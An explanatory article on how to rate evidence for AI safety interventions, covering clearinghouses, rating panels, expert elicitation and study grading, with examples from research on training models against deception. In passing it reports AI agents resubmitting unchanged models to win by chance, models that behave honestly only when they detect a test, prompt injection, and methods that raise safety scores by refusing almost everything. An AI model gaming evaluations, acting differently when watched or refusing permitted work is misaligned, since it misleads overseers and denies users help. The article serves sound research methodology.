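# Rating the evidence for AI safety interventions and judging whether findings carry over to other AI systems

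## What an evidence rating is and how far AI safety has one

An evidence rating is a judgement, made under published rules, of how well the existing studies support a claim that an intervention works. A high rating means the raters are confident that the true effect is close to the one found in the studies, while a very low rating means the true effect is probably quite different. Doctors, teachers and civil servants rely on these ratings because few of them have time to read the studies, and because a single striking result is often unreliable.

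In AI safety, an **intervention** is any deliberate change meant to make an AI system or its use safer, such as a training method, a filter that blocks dangerous requests, or a law that requires companies to report accidents. Researchers have published many studies of such interventions, but organised efforts to rate them have barely begun.

### A decision that a rating should help with

Suppose a company is about to release a language model with 72 billion parameters, the numbers that are set during training. Someone on its safety team hears that a new training method makes small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) less deceptive. Should the company rely on the method for its larger model?

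The case is close to a real one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour. One was deception, which they define as a model stating, under pressure, something it privately knows to be false. An agent had up to two days to propose a method, train a small model with it for about half an hour on one graphics processor, check the scores on several benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and try again. For deception, the small model was Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters.

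The best method reduced deception on the benchmarks that guided the search and on one that the agents never saw. It also reduced deception in Petri, an automated audit that uses multi-turn conversations to provoke bad behaviour. The gain held when the researchers applied the same method to a model 4.5 times larger, with roughly nine billion parameters.

Before taking that as a yes, the company needs to know whether the study is sound, whether all the studies agree, and whether the result holds for its own model. The paper helps much more with some of these questions than with others.

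The paper does fairly well on soundness. The winning method is the best of many noisy attempts (roughly 150 per search), so its score on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve is somewhat inflated. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this when they compare the method with ideas from human researchers. The Petri result is less prone to this inflation because nobody used Petri to pick the winner.

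There is much less evidence on agreement between studies, because there is hardly a second study of this method to compare with the first. The search succeeded on all ten kinds of bad behaviour, but each search produced its own winning method. The ten successes therefore support the claim that this way of searching finds useful methods, but add little to the claim that this particular method reduces deception.

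The company's model has eight times as many parameters as the largest model on which the researchers tried the deception method. The paper does report a result at 72 billion parameters, but for a different intervention, found in a separate search in which twelve agents spent a week looking for ways to improve Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on all ten behaviours at once. The experiment on an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 also involved a different intervention. The researchers didn't test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on other tasks, which a company may well want to do after the safety training.

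*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on AI evaluation and safety, notes that in general a study may be strong evidence that an intervention had an effect but weak evidence that the effect carries over to other models. A single overall rating for the study would hide this difference.

### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from medicine and social science, and the deception study supplies examples of nearly all of it.

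The **effect** of an intervention is the difference it makes to some outcome, compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers use a **comparison group**: similar cases that did not get the intervention. For Chen and colleagues it is the same model before the new training. They express the effect on a benchmark as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

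effect = (score after − score before) / (best possible score − score before)

A model that scores 0.4 before and 0.7 after, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap to a perfect score. If the model gets worse, the effect is negative. A weakness of this comparison is that almost any extra training might shift a model's scores a little. Training a second copy for the same half hour on unrelated material would help to separate the effect of the method from the effect of training in general. For a law, even a rough comparison group is hard to find, but companies in a neighbouring state without the law might serve, or the same companies in the years before it.

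**Internal validity** is whether the intervention caused the difference measured in the study. Some of the agents in the deception study's wider project resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. A rise obtained that way doesn't reflect better training, and Chen and colleagues ran a monitor to catch this. **Construct validity** is whether the test measures the property it is meant to measure. A model that has learned to recognise deception tests, and behaves well only during them, will score well on honesty without being honest. **External validity** is whether the result holds outside the conditions of the study, for instance in a model with 72 billion parameters when the largest one tested had nine billion. The **source system** is the AI system on which researchers made the finding, the **target system** is the one to which someone wants to apply it, and **transfer**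 means that the finding also holds in the target system.

A **study grade** is a judgement of how far to believe one study's result for the setting it tested. The deception paper would get one. A **certainty rating** covers all the relevant studies together and applies to a stated claim, such as "this method reduces deception in open-weight models of up to ten billion parameters". Widening that claim to models of any size should lower the rating, even though the studies are the same.

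A **rating panel** is the group of people who apply the rules and settle disagreements. For the deception method, the panel might consist of a few machine-learning researchers, a statistician and someone who has deployed a model. An **evidence clearinghouse** is an organization that searches for studies of interventions, grades them by published rules and publishes the ratings. If AI safety had one, the company's safety team could look up the method there instead of starting with a long technical paper.

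### Where clearinghouses came from

Clearinghouses grew out of evidence-based medicine, the movement to base treatment on trial results instead of habit or the word of senior doctors. A practising doctor cannot read every trial of a drug, and the trials often disagree, so it makes sense for somebody to collect and grade them once for everyone. Education and social policy later borrowed the idea. A head teacher choosing a reading programme faces much the same problem as the doctor.

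In Britain, several of these bodies are called What Works Centres. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes them as knowledge brokers that set priorities for evidence, help produce it, package it and promote it to decision-makers. King's College London's *what next for what works going global* cites NICE, which covers health, and the EEF, which covers education, as proof that such institutions can be independent and can last. It adds that an evidence centre can serve as an external "hard drive", preserving what officials have learned when they change jobs.

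Clearinghouses usually publish a review of the studies on an intervention and a rating of how strong the evidence is. Health has a widely used rating scheme called GRADE, and education has its own tiers. A good entry reports the size of the effect separately from the certainty of the evidence. If one company's in-house test suggests that a filter stops 95% of attacks, the effect is large but the certainty is low. Readers who see only the 95% will overrate the filter, and they may dismiss a promising idea if they see only the low rating.

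### What AI safety has so far

Health policy has established procedures for certifying evidence (deciding whether a finding is credible) and synthesising it (weighing many findings that may conflict). For AI, both kinds of procedure are still at an early stage.

AI safety has made more progress on synthesis than on certification. The best-known synthesis is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a series that governments started at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. This is not a rating panel in the sense above. According to IISD, a sustainable-development think tank, the panel shapes the report's scope and reviews drafts, while the writers keep full discretion over the text.

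The 2026 edition's table of 17 technical safeguards comes close to what a clearinghouse would publish. Each entry has a sentence or two on what the safeguard does, how well it works and where it fails, but no certainty rating. Content filters are "a very effective way" to reduce accidental harm and misuse, though some attacks get past them. Adversarial training, which trains a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them, is also effective, but "robustness challenges persist". Monitoring a model's written reasoning is an effective way to spot flaws but can also be unreliable.

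All of this may well be right, but a reader cannot tell from the wording whether "effective" rests on two studies or two hundred, or on which models, without following the citations and grading the evidence themselves. That is a reasonable limit for a report that covers the whole field and makes no specific policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the underlying evidence is thin. They find limited evidence on how safeguards perform across the many real uses of AI, and little concrete evidence on most measures for making society more resilient to AI-related harm. Their examples of such measures draw on precedents from before AI was involved.

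AI safety has made more progress in listing interventions than in rating them. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 measures against AI risks from 13 frameworks, mostly from governments, standards bodies and research organisations, and sorted nearly all of them into 23 groups. The largest groups are testing and auditing, with 127 measures, and risk management, with 125. Aligning models with human values and intentions has nine. These figures describe only what the frameworks recommend, and Saeri and colleagues state that their taxonomy does not evaluate the measures' effectiveness, cost or interactions.

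The scan is still useful to anyone who wants to build a clearinghouse, because it exposes two problems they would meet early. First, many of the 831 measures come with no statement of the risk they should reduce, and without an outcome there is no effect to rate. Second, people use the same terms for different things. "Red teaming", which roughly means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, can refer to many methods, with little consensus on who should carry them out. Pooling studies of "red teaming" could therefore mix very different interventions, as pooling trials of "surgery" would. The MIT AI Risk Initiative published the first version of the scan in July 2025 as *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) and planned to follow it with a systematic review of frameworks. That review would produce a fuller and tidier list, but someone would still have to review the studies of whether the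 measures work.

An evidence gap map, which falls between a list and a set of ratings, is a grid with interventions down the side and outcomes across the top. Each cell shows what evidence exists on that pairing. The World Health Organization and UNICEF both produce such maps. People in the AI safety community have discussed making one, using invented entries to illustrate the layout. A map is quicker to make than a full set of reviews, and its empty cells show funders which studies nobody has done. The difficulty is choosing the outcomes. Public health has outcomes that nearly everyone accepts, such as deaths and infections, but AI safety researchers would first have to agree on whether to count a better score on a deception benchmark or only a model's behavior in real use.

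Searches up to December 2026 found no clearinghouse or rating panel for AI safety interventions. An independent panel grades AI companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), but a company's good grade is not evidence that any particular measure it uses works. Global Government Forum's *Do we need a ‘What Works Centre’ for public sector AI?* argues for a British centre modelled on those in health and education. The proposed centre would focus on whether AI in public services is effective, which overlaps only partly with safety.

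Another proposal, from August 2026, would create an exchange for companies to confidentially share reports of AI security incidents and near misses. More than 120 technology organisations support it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Such reports would show where safeguards fail, but on their own they could not show how much a safeguard helps, because they include no comparison group.

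Without a clearinghouse, each review can include its own certainty ratings, but practice varies a lot. The reporting checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a paper on how to report AI evaluations, has the entry "no formal certainty assessment". Ulurmak and Kurban label the studies in their survey as high, moderate or low confidence, but they describe the labels as aids to comparison, not formal grades. A study generally gets the high label if it has peer-reviewed methods or sufficiently detailed reporting. That is a sensible filter, but a carefully reported experiment on one small model would easily pass it.

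*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review from outside AI safety, adapts GRADE to machine learning and rates its own findings. It covers ways of sending each query to a suitable model or component. Its descriptive findings, such as the common structure it reports across 2,289 studies, start at high certainty. Claims that one family of methods performs better than another start at low certainty because the original researchers chose their own baselines, and all of these claims end at low or very low. Safety researchers often choose their own baselines too, so a panel that applied similar rules to their work should probably expect many low ratings at first, including for methods that later turn out to work.

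## Setting the question and choosing the raters

Many of the questions a rating panel receives will look like "does red teaming work?" No study can answer that as it stands, because "red teaming" covers both paid specialists spending a month probing a chatbot for weaknesses and a script that tries ten thousand prompts overnight. The meaning of "work" is also unclear, since a red team might find dozens of flaws in a model that its developer then releases unchanged.

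### Writing a question that studies can answer

Medical reviewers split a question into population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO). For AI safety, the population becomes the target system, and it helps to add a fifth part, the smallest effect that would matter.

For red teaming, the intervention is the hardest part of the question to define. Red teaming doesn't change a model until someone fixes the flaws it finds, so the intervention has to include the fixes. A panel that leaves them out is asking how many flaws a red team can find, which is a reasonable question but calls for different studies. The target system matters because a chatbot that only writes text fails in different ways from an agent that can spend money. Hardly any company releases a model without testing it, so the useful comparison is with the developer's ordinary in-house tests.

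The outcome is the easiest part to get wrong. Suppose researchers measure success by repeating the red team's own attacks after the fixes. The intervention will nearly always look good, because the developer has just trained the model against those attacks. A fairer outcome uses new attacks from people who had no contact with the red team. A usable question might then read:

> For open-weight chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, does a four-week attack by outside specialists before release, followed by retraining on what they find, lower by at least five percentage points the share of harmful requests that the models answer under new attacks, compared with the developer's in-house testing alone?

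This sentence is awkward, but two people could read the same paper and agree on whether it bears on the question. Few studies, and perhaps none, will match the question exactly. The panel can still use studies of similar systems and lower its rating for the mismatch, which raters call **indirectness**.

The five percentage points are a choice. If a model receives 100,000 harmful requests a month and answers 20% of them, each point represents 1,000 harmful answers a month. If most of those answers are crude jokes, a company may not think a one-point reduction is worth a four-week delay. If they help people make nerve agents, a reduction of a tenth of a point would justify the delay.

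The threshold also affects the rating. Suppose the combined estimate is a reduction of eight points, with a plausible range from two to fourteen. A panel can be fairly sure that the true effect is above one point, but much less sure that it is above five. Anyone who sets the threshold after seeing the results can therefore choose one that produces the rating they want.

### What to settle before reading any study

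The same temptation applies to most of the other rules, so a panel should write them all into a dated protocol and publish it before it reads any of the papers.

The search rules list where the panel will look, with which search terms, and up to what date. *Evidence reviews to support evidence based policymaking*, a US government guide, leaves open whether to include only peer-reviewed papers or also working papers and other unpublished material. Including only peer-reviewed papers would miss much of the recent work on AI safety, which appears as preprints, company reports and blog posts. Including the other material would also bring in a good deal of marketing, which the panel would then have to grade accordingly. The panel should probably also write to the main laboratories to ask about experiments that failed, and record who replied.

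Some clearinghouses accept submissions as well as searching for programmes themselves. *How to Be an Informed Consumer of Evidence Ratings* (Bergum, Grigg and colleagues, 2019) compared six that rate public health measures and found that two do this. Submissions are an easy way to hear of new programmes, but people rarely submit a programme that they think has failed.

Eligibility rules determine which of the studies found will count. According to the paper *AI-Augmented Clearinghouse to Facilitate Evidence-Based Decision-Making and Social Spending*, clearinghouses in social policy commonly require that a study's groups were similar at the start, that few participants dropped out, and that the measures were reliable. Researchers testing a training method can easily meet the first requirement by starting from two identical copies of a model, but it is much harder to meet when studying a law.

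Strict eligibility rules can leave a panel with nothing to rate. A reanalysis of 131 studies of one school curriculum, described on Social Science Space, found that none would pass every threshold of the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US government. It also found that estimates from studies that met a given standard did not differ from the rest. This is a decent argument for grading weak studies instead of discarding them, though it comes from a single curriculum, and the comparison would miss any flaw that all 131 studies shared.

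The rating rules define what each rating requires, such as whether the top rating needs results from two independent teams or only one, and whether an effect must survive further training. A panel that leaves such points open will end up settling them with a particular method in mind, which its members may already like or dislike.

Conflicts of interest need their own rules. They are hard to handle in AI safety because the people who understand a training method best often work for a company that sells models, own shares in it, or would like a job there. Others have campaigned for the law under review. If a panel excludes everyone with a stake, it may lose the only people who know how the method behaves in practice. A workable compromise is to let people with a stake explain the evidence and answer questions, but not score it. Each member declares employers, shares, grants and public positions.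 Nobody scores their own study or one by their employer or a close collaborator, and the chair has no stake in the answer.

Bergum and colleagues had a small conflict of this kind, because they run one of the six clearinghouses they compared. They disclosed it and invited staff from all six to check the facts. That should catch mistakes about the other five but is less likely to reveal any leniency towards their own.

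### From separate scores to one judgement

With the protocol in place, a typical panel goes through these steps:

1. All members score the same two or three practice studies, compare notes, and repair any rule that they read differently.
2. At least two members score each real study alone, and write down a reason for every score.
3. A coordinator collects the scores and marks the disagreements.
4. The members discuss those disagreements, starting with the written reasons.
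5. They score again in private.
6. If they still differ, they vote, and publish the split along with the result.

Raters score alone so that one rater's errors don't influence another's. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three will be right 78% of the time, and a vote of five 84%. If the others follow the most senior rater, a vote of five will still be right only 70% of the time.

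Voting is quick, but a good objection can be lost if only one member has noticed the problem. Discussion brings out such objections, but the most confident speaker may win. The steps above combine the two, and it's fair to ask how much the discussion adds.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) provide some evidence on this from AI safety itself in *TASTE*. They had ten safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by an AI model from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed their differences in pairs, and then revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's preference between two proposals with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the conversation. On this measure, chance agreement would be 50%.

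Researchers' agreement with colleagues outside their conversation was 53% before the discussions and 49% after them, so the discussions did not increase agreement overall. Agreement rose only where a researcher reported strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. Each of those two figures is based on about 70 comparisons, so the nine-point rise could easily be chance. Baig and colleagues attribute the increase from 53% to 68% to the discussions combined with a filter that keeps only strongly confident judgments, but most of the increase seems to come from the filter. A panel can't use the filter in the same way because it also has to rate studies its raters are unsure about, but it can ask them how confident they are and publish the answers.

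The recorded conversations help explain why the researchers differed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both found the text confusing. In 9% one of them did not know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix these problems, but it helps less with the two most common causes, which were different expectations about how the world works, such as how well a technique will generalise (23%), and different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty (21%).

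The researchers also had only 90 minutes for each batch of 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. One reader of the forum post about *TASTE* doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. A panel that spends an afternoon on each study should misread fewer of them.

### Delphi and Cooke's method

Sometimes a panel needs a number that no study provides, such as the likely effect of a filter on a model that nobody has tested. It then has to ask experts for estimates, and there are more careful ways to do this than asking each expert in turn at a meeting.

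In the **Delphi method**, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, the experts never meet. A facilitator sends them all the same written questions, and they reply with estimates and reasons. The facilitator then sends back an anonymous summary, usually the median estimate, the spread and the main arguments. The experts revise their answers, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Because the experts don't know who made which argument, they can't give one more weight just because it came from a famous professor.

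The estimates usually move closer together. This may be because the experts learned from each other or because those with outlying estimates got tired of disagreeing, and the final numbers can't distinguish between the two. The procedure also doesn't test whether the group is good at answering questions of this kind.

The mathematician Roger Cooke designed a method that checks how well experts judge their own uncertainty. Before the real questions, each expert answers a set of calibration questions whose answers the facilitator knows but the experts don't. For example, a question might ask how many of 500 new attack prompts got past the filter of a model released last year. The expert gives three numbers: a low one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These numbers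 divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert judges their own uncertainty well, the truth should fall in these ranges, from lowest to highest, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

For N questions, write p for the expected share in each range and s for the share that actually landed there. The mismatch, added up over the four ranges, is:

mismatch = 2N × sum of s × ln(s / p)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. Statisticians calculate it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

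For example, two experts each answer 20 questions. Ideally, the four ranges would contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers. The first expert's ranges contain 1, 8, 10 and 1, which gives a mismatch of 0.22 and a calibration score of 0.97. The second expert is overconfident and gets 5 in each range, so half of the true answers lie outside limits that should have contained 90% of them. This gives a mismatch of 20.4 and a score of about 0.0001.

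Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, because a range as wide as "between 0 and 500" is rarely wrong but tells us little. The product is the expert's weight, except that experts whose calibration score falls below a chosen cut-off get none. The final answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. In the example, the first expert would effectively determine the final answer alone.

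Good calibration questions are hard to find in AI safety. They need to resemble the real questions, and an expert who was right about last year's filters may be wrong about next year's. For a question about a catastrophe in 2030, there are no closely similar questions with known answers. Cooke's method therefore suits estimates that someone can check fairly soon, such as the success rate of an attack on a new model.

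### Rating evidence and asking for opinions

A panel that rates evidence makes a claim about a set of studies, and a reader can ask its members which studies they relied on. A survey of experts reports their beliefs, which may come from the same studies, from experience in another industry, or from their colleagues' opinions. Those beliefs may well be right, but nobody can check what they are based on.

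Official bodies do blur expert consensus and empirical evidence. SAMHSA, a US health agency, suspended a register of rated programmes and put its effort into a new centre for evidence-based practice. According to *Suspension of the National Registry of Evidence-Based Programs and Practices*, the agency itself classed 66 of the new centre's 138 resources in April 2018 as expert consensus or guidelines rather than empirical evidence. Eleven were the agency's own web pages, which called certain treatments evidence-based without citing any references.

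AI safety has plenty of expert opinion and few rated studies, so the same confusion could easily arise. Two large surveys show what expert opinion can offer. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures that AI developers might take. The experts said how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

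Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information rated highest, with 70% to 91% agreement depending on the risk. Risk assessments before release got 70% to 86%, and outside audits before release got 62% to 87%. Agreement on filtering inputs and outputs varied more, from 51% to 84%. At least 91% of the experts thought each measure was technically feasible.

These percentages show how many experts think a measure would reduce a risk, not how large a reduction they expect. If 91% agree that incident reporting would reduce a risk, they might all expect a reduction of only 1%. The answers also assume that the law requires each measure, that companies carry it out well and that competent regulators oversee it. Real measures seldom meet all three conditions, so the survey is a weak guide to how well they would work in practice.

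Who took part matters too. About 80% of the experts came from universities and non-profit organisations, and six (7.9%) came from industry. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few experts from industry. Three of the paper's six authors, including the lead author, worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. A rating panel would want to declare such a connection, though it's no reason to think the answers are wrong.

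The other survey is larger and deals mainly with risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method to survey 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. The experts estimated how likely each level of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, was between 2025 and 2030. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in damage. They gave one set of estimates assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and another assuming that both make "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

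The experts put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if everyone carries on as now. With pragmatic efforts, they still put it above 5% for all 24 risks. It stayed above 10% for five, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power.

The difference between the two scenarios measures what the experts expect in a world that nobody has observed. They were judging an unspecified bundle of efforts, so a company can't use the difference to decide whether to buy a filter or hire an auditor. Neither survey can show that any measure works, or how large its effect is, but both can help a panel choose its questions. If most experts expect a lot from incident reporting and hardly anyone has studied its effects, those effects are probably worth studying.

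### When clearinghouses disagree

Even when raters look at studies, their ratings depend a good deal on who they are. The best evidence for this comes from education. Wadhwa, Zheng and Cook (2024), in *How Consistent Are Meanings of “Evidence-Based”?*, examined the standards of 12 clearinghouses and collected ratings of 1,359 programmes. Of these, 83% had only one rating. The clearinghouses gave similar ratings to only about 30% of the remaining 230 or so.

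Sparks (2024) reports in *What Does 'Evidence-Based' Mean?* that when at least two reviews of a programme agreed, they judged it ineffective more than 80% of the time. Sparks also describes how five clearinghouses rated Peer-Assisted Learning Strategies, a programme in which pupils tutor each other in reading and maths. One recommended the whole programme, and another found it promising. Two rated the reading and maths parts separately; one of these recommended the maths part, while the other found neither part promising. The fifth rated the programme outcome by outcome and recommended it for some purposes only.

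Raters disagree partly because they are answering different questions. A rating of the whole programme and a rating of its maths part can differ and both be correct, just as a method might reduce lying in a language model but not flattery. A fixed question format would remove some of the disagreement.

Wadhwa and colleagues attribute most of the inconsistency in ratings to whether a clearinghouse requires effects to be replicated, or to last, before it gives a high rating. AI clearinghouses could disagree in the same way about the deception study by Chen and colleagues, who did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A clearinghouse that requires lasting effects would have to give the method a lower rating, while another could rate it well based on the same paper.

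Clearinghouses also differ in which studies they count. *Research Clearinghouses and Standards of Evidence* (Wadhwa, Zheng and Cook) found that their rules for randomised trials are fairly uniform, but that they vary enormously in how they treat quasi-experiments, which compare groups formed without random assignment. Studies of AI laws and reporting rules will mostly be quasi-experiments, so AI clearinghouses would probably disagree on how to rate them.

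In behavioural health, the choice of studies apparently matters less than the rules for judging them. *Discrepancies in Ratings of Behavioral Healthcare Interventions Among Evidence-Based Program Resources Websites* compares sites that rated the same interventions, and finds that the number of studies two sites had evaluated made no difference to how often they agreed. The paper attributes the disagreements to the rating criteria instead, but sites that shared more criteria for judging bias agreed slightly less often (a correlation of −0.12), so it is hard to say which criteria are responsible.

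Readers can also misunderstand an accurate listing. Bergum and colleagues point out that some clearinghouses list only interventions they consider effective, while others also list those with mixed results, no effect or no qualifying studies. A reader used to the first kind of list could mistake an entry in the second for a recommendation. A clearinghouse for AI safety should print each intervention's verdict next to its name.

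### Can AI models do the rating?

AI models would be attractive raters because they are quick and cheap, and could rescore every study each time the rules change. Baig and colleagues turned their data into a benchmark that measures something close to the ability to rate studies. They kept only comparisons in which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored one proposal at least two points above the other, which left 92 pairs. A model scores a point when it picks the proposal the researcher preferred.

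The best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, picked the same proposal as the researcher who set the answer 60% of the time, and the weakest did so 41% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate the figure for human researchers at 77%. They drew scores from researchers who had not spoken with the one who set the answer, and counted how often those scores favoured the same proposal. A stricter check, which uses only pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers just 50 pairs. The test has so few pairs that each model's score has a margin of about ten points either way, so even the best model was barely above guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents, yet both scored near chance on this test.

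A panel could guard against some of the models' errors. Swapping the order of the two proposals shifted a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to. A panel that uses an AI rater should at least run every comparison in both orders and have people score a sample of the same studies.

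A low score on this benchmark means that a model disagrees with researchers about which proposals are good. The researchers may be wrong, so a low-scoring model could still be good at judging which proposals will work.

Rating finished studies is also different from judging proposals. A proposal has no results yet, so the judge has to guess how the research would turn out and how much anyone would care. With a finished study, a panel can answer many of its questions by reading about the method and data, such as whether the researchers used a comparison group or tested on examples that the model had not seen in training. People and models should both do better on these questions than on proposals, so neither 77% nor 60% should be taken as the accuracy of an evidence rating.

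The advantage shrinks when a panel asks whether a result will carry over to an untested system. Raters can't settle that from what they read, and expectations about how well a technique generalises were among the largest sources of disagreement between the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study. Baig and colleagues advise giving raters work within their own narrow specialities. For a panel, this probably means having one group judge the experiment and other people, who know the target system well, judge the transfer.

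## Grading a single study

Version 5.0 of the What Works Clearinghouse handbook (2022) has some of the most detailed rules for grading a study. They were written for education research, but nearly every step has a counterpart in an AI experiment.

The clearinghouse gives each finding one of three grades. "Meets standards without reservations" means the reviewers are highly confident that the intervention caused the measured effect. "Meets standards with reservations" means they can't sufficiently rule out another cause. "Does not meet standards" means there isn't enough evidence that the intervention caused anything. The grade doesn't depend on whether the intervention worked, so a careful trial that finds a reading programme had no effect can get the top grade.

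A panel should grade each claim in an AI safety paper separately, because these papers often report many findings of uneven quality. Giving the whole study the grade of its best main finding would be too generous.

### Eligibility and design

Reviewers first check that a study is public, describes its methods and results in full, and uses a design they know how to judge. They also require it to be less than about 20 years old. For AI, a panel would care more about whether the paper identifies the exact model version, the training data and the method for scoring answers.

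The next criterion is how the researchers formed their groups. A study can earn the top grade only if the researchers controlled who got the intervention, as in a randomised trial, where chance decides. Quasi-experiments, which include most studies of AI laws, can earn the middle grade at best.

With a downloadable model, researchers can do better than random assignment, because two copies start out identical, even in ways nobody thought to measure.

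The clearinghouse doesn't review studies that only test one group of pupils before and after a programme, because pupils grow up and schools change between the tests. A stored model doesn't change on its own, so a before-and-after comparison of the same model is much sounder. This doesn't apply to a model that people reach through a company's website, because the company may update it between the two tests. The update would be a **confounding factor**, something that is always present in one group and never in the other. A finding with a confounding factor fails, and its review stops.

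Another common confounding factor is a group with only one member. If a single school tries a new curriculum and does well, the reason may be an unusually good head teacher. The AI counterpart is a single training run. A number called the **random seed** fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Suppose three runs with a new method score 72, 65 and 70, and three runs with ordinary training score 66, 69 and 63. The averages differ by three points, but someone who stopped after the first run of each would report a gain of six.

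### Discarded runs and unequal groups

People drop out of trials, and the clearinghouse looks at both the overall dropout rate and the difference between the groups. If 10% drop out overall, it accepts a difference of up to 6.3 percentage points, or 10.9 if the intervention is unlikely to affect who leaves. It chose these limits to keep the likely bias below 0.05 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores typically spread around their average.)

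In AI experiments, discarded runs are the equivalent of dropouts. Suppose researchers start 20 runs with a new method and 20 without, then exclude four of the treated models because they started producing gibberish. The overall loss is only 10%, but the difference between the groups is 20 percentage points, nearly double the more lenient limit. An average of the remaining 16 treated models would leave out the one in five that the method ruined.

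A school trial that loses too many pupils can still get the middle grade if the remaining groups were similar at the start. This remedy doesn't work for copies of a model, because they were identical at the start. It makes more sense to count ruined models as failures and include their scores.

Excluding participants can damage a trial more than losing them to dropout. The clearinghouse treats a trial as compromised if researchers exclude people for a reason the intervention could have affected, such as removing frequent absentees from a trial of an attendance programme. Researchers testing a method that makes models more cautious would make the same mistake if they left out every conversation in which a model refused to answer.

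When the groups were not randomly assigned, reviewers check how similar they were beforehand, which is called **baseline equivalence**. A difference of up to 0.05 standard deviations is acceptable. Between 0.05 and 0.25, the researchers must adjust for it statistically, and above 0.25 the finding fails the check. Suppose companies in one state averaged 12 AI incidents a year before a reporting law took effect, companies in a neighbouring state averaged 10, and the standard deviation was 10. The difference is 0.2 standard deviations, so the finding is acceptable if the researchers adjust for it.

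### Tests, judges and side effects

The clearinghouse also checks the tests. A test must appear to measure what it is supposed to, give consistent results, and work the same way for both groups. It also mustn't favour one group by resembling what that group practised, as a vocabulary test would if its words came from only one group's textbook.

AI researchers address the last problem with **held-out tests**, which play no part in training a model or choosing a method. Chen and colleagues showed how much these tests matter for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model processes. They let AI agents search for a defence using only one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third.

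Many safety tests use another AI model as a judge, since nobody has time to read thousands of answers. The clearinghouse's rule for human raters is a reasonable starting point. Two raters must agree on at least 80% of judgments, with at least a fifth of the judgments scored twice, and their **kappa** must be at least 0.60. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

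Suppose 90% of a model's answers are harmless. Two raters who each label 90% of the answers harmless at random will agree 82% of the time. A judge that agrees with a person on 88% of the answers sounds good, but its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.33.

Even a judge with a high kappa can bias the comparison if its errors favour one model. For example, the treated model may write longer and politer answers, and the judge may rate polite answers as safe when they aren't. People should therefore score a sample of answers from each model without knowing which model wrote them, and the panel should compare the judge's errors on the two samples.

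Side effects need a separate check, because the easiest way to make a model safer is to make it refuse everything. In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, agents tried to improve a model's score on one benchmark of harmful requests. The methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6%, so the failed methods would have ranked higher on safety scores alone. Across these searches, the share of harmless requests a model answered fell as low as 6%.

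### The best of 150 attempts

Schools rarely test 150 versions of a curriculum and report the best one, but AI researchers can easily do this with training methods. Suppose all 150 methods are equally good, and each score is the true value plus random noise that follows a bell curve. Any one score has a 99.53% chance of being less than 2.6 standard deviations too high. The chance that this is true of all 150 is:

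0.9953^150 ≈ 0.49

When 150 equally good models are tested, there is about a 50% chance that the best score is more than 2.6 standard deviations too high. On a benchmark of 200 questions, the score of a model that is right 70% of the time has a standard deviation of about 3.2 percentage points. The top model will therefore typically score about eight points above its true accuracy.

The calculation is a worst case, because some methods really are better than others. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and τ that of the true differences between methods, the winner's expected excess is roughly:

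excess = 2.6 × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

If the true differences are twice as large as the noise, the excess falls to about 1.2 standard deviations of noise, or just under four points in the example. The excess is even smaller if all the methods are tested on the same questions, because an unusually easy set raises all their scores.

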